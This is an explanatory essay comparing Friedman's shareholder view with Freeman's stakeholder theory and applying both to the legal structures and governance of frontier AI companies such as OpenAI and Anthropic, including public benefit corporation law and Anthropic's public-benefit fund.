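# Friedman's Shareholder View and Stakeholder Theory: What AI Companies Owe Beyond Profit

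## Whom a company's managers answer to, and how the AI companies are set up

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders, within the rules of society. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of it in a 1970 magazine essay. Stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman set out in a 1984 book, holds that managers owe something to every stakeholder, meaning any person or group that can affect the company's pursuit of its aims or that the company affects. Stakeholders include workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours, as well as shareholders.

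Half a century before Freeman wrote, American lawyers were already arguing over whom a company's managers answer to. The question now matters for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have made benefiting humanity part of their legal purposes while raising very large sums from investors who expect a return.

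### Shareholders, directors and a factory on a river

Shareholders supply a company with money and get shares in exchange. A share usually carries a vote and a claim on the profits. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and leaves the rest to the executives. Writers on the subject tend to call both directors and executives "managers".

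Suppose a company owns a dye factory on a river and has ten thousand shareholders, none of whom has ever visited it. Economists describe the relation between these shareholders and the managers as one of principal and agent. A principal is someone on whose behalf another person, the agent, acts, and the difficulty is that agents know more than their principals and have wishes of their own. The factory's chief executive might like a private jet. No single shareholder loses enough by the jet to make a fight worthwhile. The law's main answer is fiduciary duty, the duty of directors to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Loyalty rules out decisions that line a director's own pocket, and care obliges directors to inform themselves before they decide. (The economists' picture is looser than the law. Directors do not take orders from shareholders, and in Delaware, where most large American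 companies incorporate, they owe their duty to the corporation as well as to its shareholders.)

A filter for the factory's waste would cost the company $1 million a year. Without it, the dye does $3 million of damage a year to the catch of fishing families downstream. That damage is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on people outside its transactions. The families don't buy from the factory or sell to it, so their loss doesn't appear in its accounts. If the law forbids the dumping, both sides of the dispute agree that the directors must stop it. The case is harder if the law doesn't forbid it, or doesn't yet. The question is then whether the directors may, or must, spend $1 million that would otherwise go to shareholders to spare strangers $3 million in losses.

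### Berle against Dodd

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, opened the dispute over whom managers answer to in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931. By then, shares in the biggest companies were spread among so many small investors that the managers answered to almost nobody, and Berle feared they would enrich themselves. He proposed that managers hold all their powers in trust and use them only for the benefit of all the shareholders, in proportion to their holdings.

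E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in the same journal in 1932. He shared the worry about self-dealing but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that the law permits and encourages business because business serves the community, so a company has a social service to perform as well as profits to make. He added that public opinion was coming to expect managers to look after employees and customers.

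Berle replied later that year that lawyers should not give up the duty to shareholders until somebody had worked out a clear and enforceable scheme of duties to others. Otherwise, managers would answer to everyone in general, and no particular group could hold them to account. This argument was narrower than its reputation suggests, since it did not depend on shareholders deserving the money more than anyone else. By 1954 Berle had conceded that events had settled the matter in Dodd's favor, at least for the time being. But the objection remains, and the newer legal forms that the AI companies use are partly an attempt to meet it.

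### What American law requires

Two court cases support the shareholder view. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped the Ford Motor Company's special dividends, although the company had a surplus of more than $100 million. He said he wanted to cut the price of cars, employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and were building their own cars, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million because a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". The judges refused to block Ford's planned new plant, however, saying they were not business experts.

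*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the modern Delaware counterpart. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, the classified-ads site, and ran it more or less as a community service. eBay held a 28% stake and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a "poison pill" to keep eBay from one day taking over and changing craigslist's culture. A poison pill issues many cheap new shares when an unwelcome buyer acquires too many. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the pill down. It reasoned that because craigslist's directors had chosen the for-profit form, they could not use their powers to defend a policy of not seeking value for stockholders.

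The business judgment rule is a counterweight to these cases. Courts presume that directors are acting in the company's interest, and decline to second-guess their decisions, if the directors have no personal stake, have informed themselves and act in good faith. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that its president, Philip Wrigley, would not install floodlights for profitable night games, partly out of concern for the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case. The judges observed that a decaying neighbourhood might hurt attendance in the long run, and said the choice was for the directors to make.

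Scholars still disagree about what the law requires of directors. The law professor Lynn Stout argued that there is no general duty to maximise profit, and that the famous sentence in *Dodge v. Ford* was a passing remark in a dispute between a controlling owner and minority shareholders. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has read Delaware's cases as allowing directors to attend to other groups only as a means to the shareholders' good. Strine's reading fits *eBay* better, but Stout's fits what happens in most boardrooms. A dye company's board is safe in practically any American court if it buys the filter and records that it expects fewer lawsuits and easier hiring. It would give a plaintiff grounds to sue if it announced that it was buying the filter for the fishermen alone and that shareholders would never gain by it.

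Directors of a Delaware company have much less discretion when they sell it for cash, because they must then seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argued that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by rejecting Elon Musk's offer when it was so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate.

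### The public benefit corporation

Since 2013 Delaware has let founders avoid the rule in *eBay* by forming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. A PBC's directors must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and that public benefit. If the dye company were a PBC, its directors would have to weigh the fishermen's $3 million, but they would not have to buy the filter, because the statute does not set how much weight each interest gets. The statute also protects the directors' decision as long as they were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

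Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold allows many more investors to sue. The fishermen cannot sue, and the statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit. Shareholders who do sue will rarely collect damages, because the 2020 amendments made clear that a disinterested director's failure to strike the balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or hire an outside auditor.

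Few listed companies have taken this form. ABC News gave the examples of the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems, which are all far smaller than the AI companies.

### Who controls the frontier AI companies

A PBC charter specifies what directors must weigh, but not who picks them. The AI companies differ a good deal in who does.

| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Public benefit in the charter |
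| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | That artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic PBC | Delaware PBC, on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' special share normally decides the other three | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
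| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed Delaware corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half the votes | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, among whom Elon Musk holds most of the votes | None |

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but its power does not depend on its stake. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School, explains that the Foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can veto major transactions, and that its Safety and Security Committee can block any PBC action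 related to safety and security. On those matters, the PBC's directors must disregard investors' interests. The two boards also have nearly the same members, since all but one of the Foundation's directors sit on the PBC's board.

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors to protect the company's stated mission. OpenAI's guardians have outside oversight because the Foundation is a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can police its conduct. The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute itself does not provide this check.

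Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated, and it changed when the company went public. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of stock. Two of these classes carry most of the control, and each consists of a single share with no claim on profits.

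The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share, which carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic set the trust up in 2023 as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which trustees manage to serve a purpose rather than a beneficiary (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and they choose their own successors. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; the security scholar Richard Fontaine; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust to take an executive post at Anthropic (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris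 Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). Under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, a point that *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed. It influences the company through the directors it picks and the advice it gives.

The seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the board seats the trust does not fill. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the conditions on it. New stock cannot dilute the 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders. It lapses once the holding company has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public investors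 buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, and the prospectus warns that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, which are business partners as well as investors, mainly hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote.

Anthropic's employees can overrule the trust in some circumstances. One of the trust's four directors is "designated." When the trust names that director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the filing. Employees other than the founders hold a fifth class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters of this kind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded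 more broadly from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

In accounts from before the listing, stockholders held that power. Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" by which a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and dismiss its directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written in early October, loops (2026) found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In any case, after the listing no supermajority of the general vote is possible without the founders' 50.1%, so outside investors could not use such a switch on their own.

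The other two companies have simpler structures. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders, and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, is ultimately responsible for it. Google's founders, Page and Brin, keep their majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Their position resembles that of Anthropic's founders, except that no trust picks any of Alphabet's directors and no charter requires the board to weigh a public benefit against profit. Only the business judgment rule protects a decision by Alphabet's directors to put safety first.

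xAI once had a wider duty and gave it up. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, and it dropped that status the following year. It is now a division of SpaceX, as the research firm PitchBook (2026) classes it. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, a record until Anthropic's $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before it absorbed xAI, SpaceX's filings with the American communications regulator gave Musk close to four-fifths of the votes on less than half of the equity. A public investor in SpaceX therefore has about as little say as one in Anthropic, and the person with the say has no legal duty to anyone beyond the company and its shareholders.

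## Friedman's case for profit within the rules

Berle feared that managers with duties to everyone would not be accountable to anyone. Friedman turned a similar fear into an argument about democracy. In 1970, executives were giving speeches about their companies' social conscience, and activists calling themselves Campaign GM asked General Motors' shareholders to put public representatives on the board, but got less than 3% of the vote. Friedman (1970) objected to both the executives and the activists in *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for the *New York Times Magazine*.

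### Taxes without an election

Friedman began with the claim that only people have responsibilities. He allowed that a corporation, as an artificial person, may have artificial responsibilities, but held that "business" as a whole has none. Anyone who talks about the social responsibility of business therefore has to say which people they mean, and in a large company those people are the executives.

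Friedman argues that an executive works for the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within society's rules. The executive also has duties as a private person, to family, conscience, church or country, and may give away income or refuse to work for certain companies because of them. In doing so, the executive acts as a principal, spending their own money and time.

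If the dye factory's chief executive buys the filter because it will make hiring easier, that is ordinary good management. Friedman argued that the phrase "social responsibility" means something distinct only if the executive acts against the owners' interest. His examples were holding down a price to fight inflation, cutting pollution more than the company's interest or the law requires, and hiring the long-term unemployed over better-qualified applicants.

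When an executive spends company money on a social cause, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Any of them could have given the money to the cause themselves, so the executive makes a difference only by spending it in a way they would not have chosen. Friedman concluded that the executive is in effect levying taxes and deciding how to spend them. Governments do this too, but voters choose them, and constitutions separate the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge disputes. The executive would hold all three powers. Friedman added that shareholders get to pick executives only because executives serve shareholders, so if executives are going to act as civil servants, a political process should select them.

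Friedman also had practical doubts. Someone who is good at making dye has no special knowledge of inflation. Lowering the price of dye might reduce inflation, or customers might spend the savings elsewhere, or the company might produce less and cause a shortage. Even an executive who knew the answer would not know how much of the cost the company should bear. Shareholders may also fire a generous executive, and customers and employees may leave for less scrupulous rivals. This last point is in slight tension with the tax argument, because executives who quickly lost their jobs or customers this way could do very little taxing. The tax argument therefore matters most for companies with enough market power to be generous at other people's expense.

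Friedman expected the objection that politics is too slow for urgent problems. He doubted that businessmen do much good when they try to solve such problems, but his main reply was that people who argue this way "have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens" and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. That is a good reply if voters have considered and rejected a law on river dumping, but it is much weaker if they have not yet heard of the problem, because nobody has tried to persuade them.

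Friedman also thought much of the talk about social responsibility disguised self-interest. The main employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract staff and reduce theft, then call the spending social responsibility because that sounds better. If AI companies are right that safety sells, their safety spending would belong in the same category. Friedman admitted that he could not consistently ask executives to stop talking this way for the good of society, since that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. But he admired owners who refused to do it. He thought such talk led the public to see profit as wicked and so made government control more likely.

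### What the slogan leaves out

Many people know only the headline of Friedman's essay, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, searched educational websites and found 4,980 results for the headline and 416 for the qualification in the essay's closing quotation. In that quotation, from his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman says a company must stay within "the rules of the game", meaning "open and free competition without deception or fraud". A company that lies about its product's dangers therefore breaks Friedman's rule, even if the lie is profitable.

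Earlier in the essay, Friedman set a wider limit, the rules "embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and he never reconciled the two. If everyone in the dye trade thinks it shameful to poison a river, the wider limit forbids a factory from doing so, while the narrower one allows it as long as the factory dumps its waste openly. His pollution example, which mentions the law and the company's interest but not custom, suggests that he leaned towards the narrower limit. The difference could matter for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks for testing models for dangerous abilities. If such testing has become an ethical custom, an executive who skips it to save money breaks Friedman's wider rule even where no statute requires the tests.

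Friedman's argument also depends partly on competition. In *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, the Chicago economist Luigi Zingales cited a passage in *Capitalism and Freedom* where Friedman argued that a firm in a competitive market has too little power to have social responsibilities, whereas a monopolist "is visible and has power". Zingales inferred that one can ask what Google and Facebook owe society within Friedman's view. The same reasoning would apply to the few frontier AI companies, at least if they gain real market power. But in the book's next sentence, Friedman warned that applying the idea of social responsibility widely would destroy a free society, so he conceded less than Zingales suggests.

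The essay makes two exceptions. A person who owns the whole dye factory may buy the filter out of conscience, because the money is their own. Customers and employees might bear some of the cost, but Friedman expected their share to be minor because a sole owner seldom has monopoly power. People may also found a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, and its manager should then pursue that purpose instead of profit. In both cases the person in charge follows the wishes of whoever put up the money. Friedman's case for profit rests on this same loyalty, since profit is what most shareholders want.

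Elrick and Thies went further and argued that Friedman came to endorse stakeholder theory. They cite a 2005 debate in *Reason* magazine, in which John Mackey, co-founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods, said that a company should create value for its customers, employees, suppliers and community as well as its investors. Friedman replied that he and Mackey differed mostly in rhetoric, but he said so because he thought Whole Foods' spending on these groups served its profits. He did not agree to spending that would never be profitable, and the filter may well be spending of that kind.

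### Whether shareholders own the company

Lynn Stout, who denied that American law requires directors to maximise profit, also rejected Friedman's premise that executives are the owners' employees. She argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that shareholders own only their shares. The company is a legal person that owns its assets and employs its executives. Someone who holds 1% of the dye company's shares can't take 1% of the dye or give the chief executive an order. Shareholders also don't automatically receive what is left after the company has paid its bills, since the board can keep the money or spend it on higher wages.

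Stout was right about the law, but Friedman's defenders don't need to claim that shareholders own the company. Zingales described the company as a set of contracts in which shareholders are the residual claimants, who get whatever remains after all fixed claims are paid. Any departure from profit reduces what they receive, so he called it a form of taxation that only the shareholders may impose on themselves. The board's discretion over dividends complicates this account, but shareholders still lose when the company spends $1 million on something that brings in nothing. The tax argument also never depended on ownership, because Friedman applied it to customers and employees too, and nobody thinks they own the company.

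Stout's objection is stronger against the idea that shareholders have a natural right to set the company's aim. If their position rests on contract and convenience, founders can offer a different contract, as they do in a public benefit corporation.

### Shareholders who want more than money

Oliver Hart and Zingales accepted Friedman's principle but disputed what follows from it. In their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, they pointed out that people who pay extra for a cleaner car still care about pollution when they buy shares. Friedman would have let the company make the money and the shareholders give it away. Hart and Zingales replied that this works only if shareholders can repair a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. In one of their examples, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings would probably achieve more by having Walmart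 stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by giving her dividends to a gun-control campaign.

Suppose a shareholder in the dye factory cares half as much about a dollar lost by the fishing families as about a dollar of her own. She won't send them a cheque, because a dollar in their hands is worth only 50 cents to her. But each dollar the company spends on the filter saves the families three dollars, which she values at $1.50, so she wants the company to install it. A board that skips the filter to maximise profit on her behalf serves her badly. The argument is stronger for the worst harms that people fear from AI, because shareholders couldn't use their dividends to repair them.

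Hart and Zingales proposed that shareholders vote on such policies. Friedman had already answered this kind of proposal when he considered Campaign GM, writing that activist shareholders were trying to make other shareholders contribute to causes against their will. If 60% vote for the filter, the other 40% pay for it too. The 40% did buy shares knowing that majorities decide, and they can sell, though perhaps at a lower price. Hart and Zingales saw another difficulty. A bidder who cares only about money can offer a little more for each share, and each small shareholder may accept, reasoning that one sale will not decide whether the river is polluted.

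If their scheme works, it changes what managers should do for shareholders, but shareholders stay in charge. The families' losses count only as far as shareholders care about them. The scheme would also change little at Anthropic, Alphabet or SpaceX, where founders control most of the general vote.

### Companies that help write the rules

Friedman's division of labour requires lawmakers to deal with externalities while companies seek profit within the law. But a company may find it cheaper to stop a law than to obey it. If the dye company can defeat a bill on river dumping by spending $200,000, it avoids spending $1 million a year on a filter, so if its duty is to maximise profit, it seems it should lobby. We can then infer little about what the public wants from the absence of a law.

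AI companies and their backers spend heavily on politics. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours regulation.

Friedman disapproved of businessmen in politics, and in the essay he criticises those who had called for wage and price controls. His defenders can argue that buying political protection violates "open and free competition", and that the cure is a government with fewer favours to hand out. That works for tariffs and licences, where a company wants the government to act, but it does not help the fishing families, because the dye company wants the government to do nothing. Defenders can also reply, correctly, that executives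 with wide social duties lobby too and may be more confident in their own motives, so stakeholder theory has the same problem. The lobbying objection leaves the tax argument intact, but it weakens the assumption that a company has done enough for outsiders once it has obeyed the law.

### The argument turned on AI companies

A recent target of Friedman's argument is the fund that Anthropic announced on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Subject to stockholders' approval, the company promised 5% of its shares to a subsidiary that might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". It gave the instability that AI could cause for workers as an example of a problem that may need bold approaches. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, but that promise does not cover the rest of the company's money.

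According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), which drew on the final prospectus, Anthropic had transferred 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund by 19 November. The 847 million non-voting shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. The board may, but does not have to, contribute up to 2% more of the company's shares when the price reaches a milestone of 50% above the offering price, and again at each further rise of 50%. A milestone counts as reached only if the shares close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days and their average price over the last ten days before the contribution is also above it.

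The day after the announcement, Dmitri Bolt (2026) attacked the fund in *Anthropic’s Job Is to Build Better AI*, a column for the conservative site Townhall. In an argument very close to Friedman's, Bolt objected that executives would be defining the public good themselves and paying for it with other people's money. Executives may give away their own wealth, he wrote, but a corporate mission lets a handful of them act on everyone else's behalf.

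Bolt's complaint about the money is the weaker of the two. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but much of that figure comes from the co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their holdings and from employees' gifts. Friedman and Bolt both approve of people giving away their own property. (The founders can revoke their pledges, so the 20% is not settled.) The company made the first 5% conditional on its stockholders' consent, and new investors could read about it before they bought. The later 2% steps look more like what Friedman called a tax, because the board alone decides each one.

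Bolt has a stronger case on who decides how the fund's money is spent. Anthropic's board will direct the spending until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers will then take over: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Jack Clark, another co-founder; and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Legislatures usually make decisions such as which displaced workers should receive cash, and how much.

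In the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (2026), a columnist drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar premises. The columnist predicted that AI companies will maximise shareholders' returns up to the limits of the law, that profit will beat their internal principles "every time", and that investors who have put in enormous sums will sack Dario Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman if either leans too far towards safety. The columnist did not regret this, since profit and the common good usually align. But companies pay for their externalities only when forced to, so citizens have to manage some of AI's risks through law. The column recommends matching particular rules to particular harms, and holding AI companies liable much as makers of explosives are.

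Friedman would probably have accepted the division of labour, if not all of the regulation. But the prediction about sackings is too simple, because outside investors control neither company's board and so cannot vote out Altman or Amodei. Their leverage is that the companies need their money. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company in that position has to keep investors willing to buy more of its shares.

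### When investors agreed in advance

Friedman's agency argument has much less force against Anthropic than against General Motors. Friedman wanted executives to follow their employers' wishes, and allowed that employers may have aims other than money. The public bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic told these buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it was a public benefit corporation, bound to weigh more than their returns. It also warned that decisions made for the public benefit might reduce its revenue and earnings. An Anthropic executive who gives up some profit for safety is therefore acting on terms the investors accepted.

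That consent has limits. Some people surely bought the shares only to make money, though they had notice of the terms. A bigger problem is that the terms are vague. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, and one of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, said the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors agreed to less than Anthropic's leaders may one day ask of them. But the company openly warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

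If investors have consented to the mission, the objection that executives are spending other people's money no longer holds. But that consent gives executives no authority over people who never bought a share. Workers who may lose their jobs to AI did not choose Anthropic's directors, and neither did the people who would suffer in a catastrophe. They could still ask "who elected you?" even if every shareholder approved of the mission.

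The same question applies to a company that seeks only profit. If it releases a risky model because the law permits it, its executives have also made a decision for millions of outsiders without an election. Friedman's tax argument obscures this because it treats profit as the neutral course. When the dye company declines to buy the filter, it keeps $1 million and the families lose $3 million. Whether the filter taxes shareholders or the dumping taxes the families depends on who had the right to the clean river, which the law has not yet settled.

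Anthropic's dispute with the American government shows how hard this is in practice. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, and the disputed uses included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic risked losing government business by refusing, which is some evidence against the claim that profit always comes first.

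Anthropic's unelected leaders refused a deal with an elected government that wanted to do something lawful. But Friedman valued markets because they let people decline deals they dislike, as Anthropic did. His argument implies that the executives of an ordinary company should sell whatever law and ethical custom allow, and leave further limits to lawmakers. His opponents believe that people who can foresee a serious harm may refuse to take part in it before a law requires them to.

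## Freeman's case for duties to everyone a company affects

Anyone who thinks executives may restrain their companies before a law requires it has to say whose interests they should weigh, and how heavily. R. Edward Freeman gave the best-known answer to the first question in *Strategic Management* (1984). The book was mostly advice on running a company well, and the moral argument came later.

### From strategy to ethics

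Freeman, who had worked with executives at the Wharton School, thought that consumer groups, environmentalists, regulators and foreign competitors kept catching companies off guard. He advised managers to map all the company's stakeholders, work out what each group wanted, and negotiate before a quarrel started. The dye factory would include the fishing families on its map out of prudence, because they might sue, blockade its dock or win a law against dumping. Freeman wrote that some companies must count terrorist groups as stakeholders, since such groups can disrupt the business, but he plainly did not mean that companies owe terrorists anything.

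Managers can't use a definition that includes terrorists to decide whom they have duties to. Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston (1995) separated three claims that writers had confused. The descriptive claim is that managers balance the interests of several groups. The instrumental claim is that companies that do this well perform better by ordinary measures such as profit. The normative claim is that each group's interests matter for their own sake, whether or not attending to them is profitable. Donaldson and Preston argued that stakeholder theory rests on the normative claim, and they found the evidence for the instrumental claim inconclusive. A manager who relied on the instrumental claim alone would also have no reason to buy a filter that never paid for itself.

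Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood (1997) argued that how much attention managers give a group depends on its power over the company, the legitimacy of its claim and the urgency of that claim. Managers listen to groups with all three. A group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power has to rely on someone else's power. Their example was the residents and wildlife of Prince William Sound after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, and the fishing families are in the same position. If they are right, managers left to themselves will tend to neglect the people for whom the moral argument matters most.

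Freeman disliked dividing the theory up. In 1994 he attacked what he called the separation thesis, the idea that business decisions and moral decisions are different in kind. A board that skips the filter has decided who will bear a loss, so it has made a moral choice even if it records only a saving in the minutes. His argument doesn't establish which choice is right, and Freeman deliberately left room for companies to adopt different moral foundations.

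Freeman later argued that Friedman's view is compatible with his own. A company makes money in the long run only if customers want its products, people want to work there and its neighbours put up with it, so an executive who follows Friedman has to manage stakeholders anyway. That is true and applies to much of ordinary business, but not to the filter if it will never pay for itself. In that case Friedman would wait for a law, whereas a manager who accepts the normative claim has a reason to act now.

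### Jensen's objection

The financial economist Michael Jensen (2001) agreed that a company cannot prosper by mistreating the people it depends on. But he objected that telling managers to serve all stakeholders gives them no way to choose when stakeholders' interests conflict. Nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. He proposed that managers maximise the company's long-run market value and look after stakeholders as far as that requires. He also suspected that some managers liked having several goals because nobody could then show that they had failed.

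Suppose an AI company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and its board must either release it now or test it for three more months. Compared with waiting, releasing now earns investors $2 billion and is worth $1 billion to users. It costs the workers it displaces $0.5 billion in wages. It also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyberattack that would cost the public $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the board gives each dollar lost by workers and the public a weight of *w*, and each dollar gained by investors and users a weight of 1, the net benefit of releasing now, in billions, is

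3 − 1.5*w*

A board should release the model if it counts everyone's dollars equally (*w* = 1), but should wait if it gives losses three times the weight (*w* = 3), perhaps because the losers never agreed to the risk. Neither stakeholder theory nor Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations specifies which *w* to use.

Jensen's rule does give an answer, but it can be a bad one. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the attack would destroy it, their expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion they gain, so under the rule the company should release. If the attack would cost the public $10 trillion, the public's expected loss rises to $10 billion, but the shareholders' stays at $1 billion, so under the rule the company should still release. Jensen accepted that maximising value serves society only where there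 are no externalities or monopolies, and he left those problems to government. His view therefore has the same difficulty as Friedman's with companies that help write the rules.

Freeman and his colleagues reply that managers should first try to change the options. The company could give the model to the maintainers of widely used software two months before anyone else, so that they can fix the flaws it finds. The company would keep much of the revenue, and the risk would fall. If a conflict remains, managers must choose, then keep looking for ways to help whoever lost out. Judges and hospital administrators make such choices without a formula. Applying Jensen's measure also takes guesswork, because nobody knows how a release will affect a company's value in ten years.

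These replies show that a board can choose for good reasons without a formula. Accountability remains a problem, because directors can justify almost any decision by changing how much weight they give each interest. A charter can help by fixing priorities, as OpenAI's does for safety and security. But Fried and Reiter note that many AI projects probably raise safety or security issues, so somebody still has to decide when the priority applies.

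### What the signatories of 2019 did

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, dropped its earlier endorsement of shareholder primacy. In its new statement, 181 chief executives promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, then both at Harvard Law School, checked whether the companies had changed anything. They asked 173 companies which decision-maker had approved signing. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the board had not approved it. Boards normally approve major policy changes, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives didn't think they were making one. They also read two years of corporate documents from the more than 130 signatories listed in the United States. Most companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders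 first. Shareholders filed over 40 proposals about carrying out the statement, and no company accepted that the statement required any change.

The survey is weaker evidence than the documents, because most companies didn't answer, and a company that believed it already served its stakeholders would have seen no need for a vote. The documents also reveal little about how a company treats people. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal studied conduct and found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than comparable companies. Bebchuk and Tallarita blamed incentives, since shareholders elect the directors and companies pay directors largely in shares. OpenAI and Anthropic changed who elects their directors, so they are a better test of whether a duty to everyone a company affects can work.

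### A stakeholder with no vote

In a 2015 message reproduced in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Sam Altman proposed an AI project structured so that the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Its staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The project was meant to benefit both the world and its staff, although only the staff could threaten to leave.

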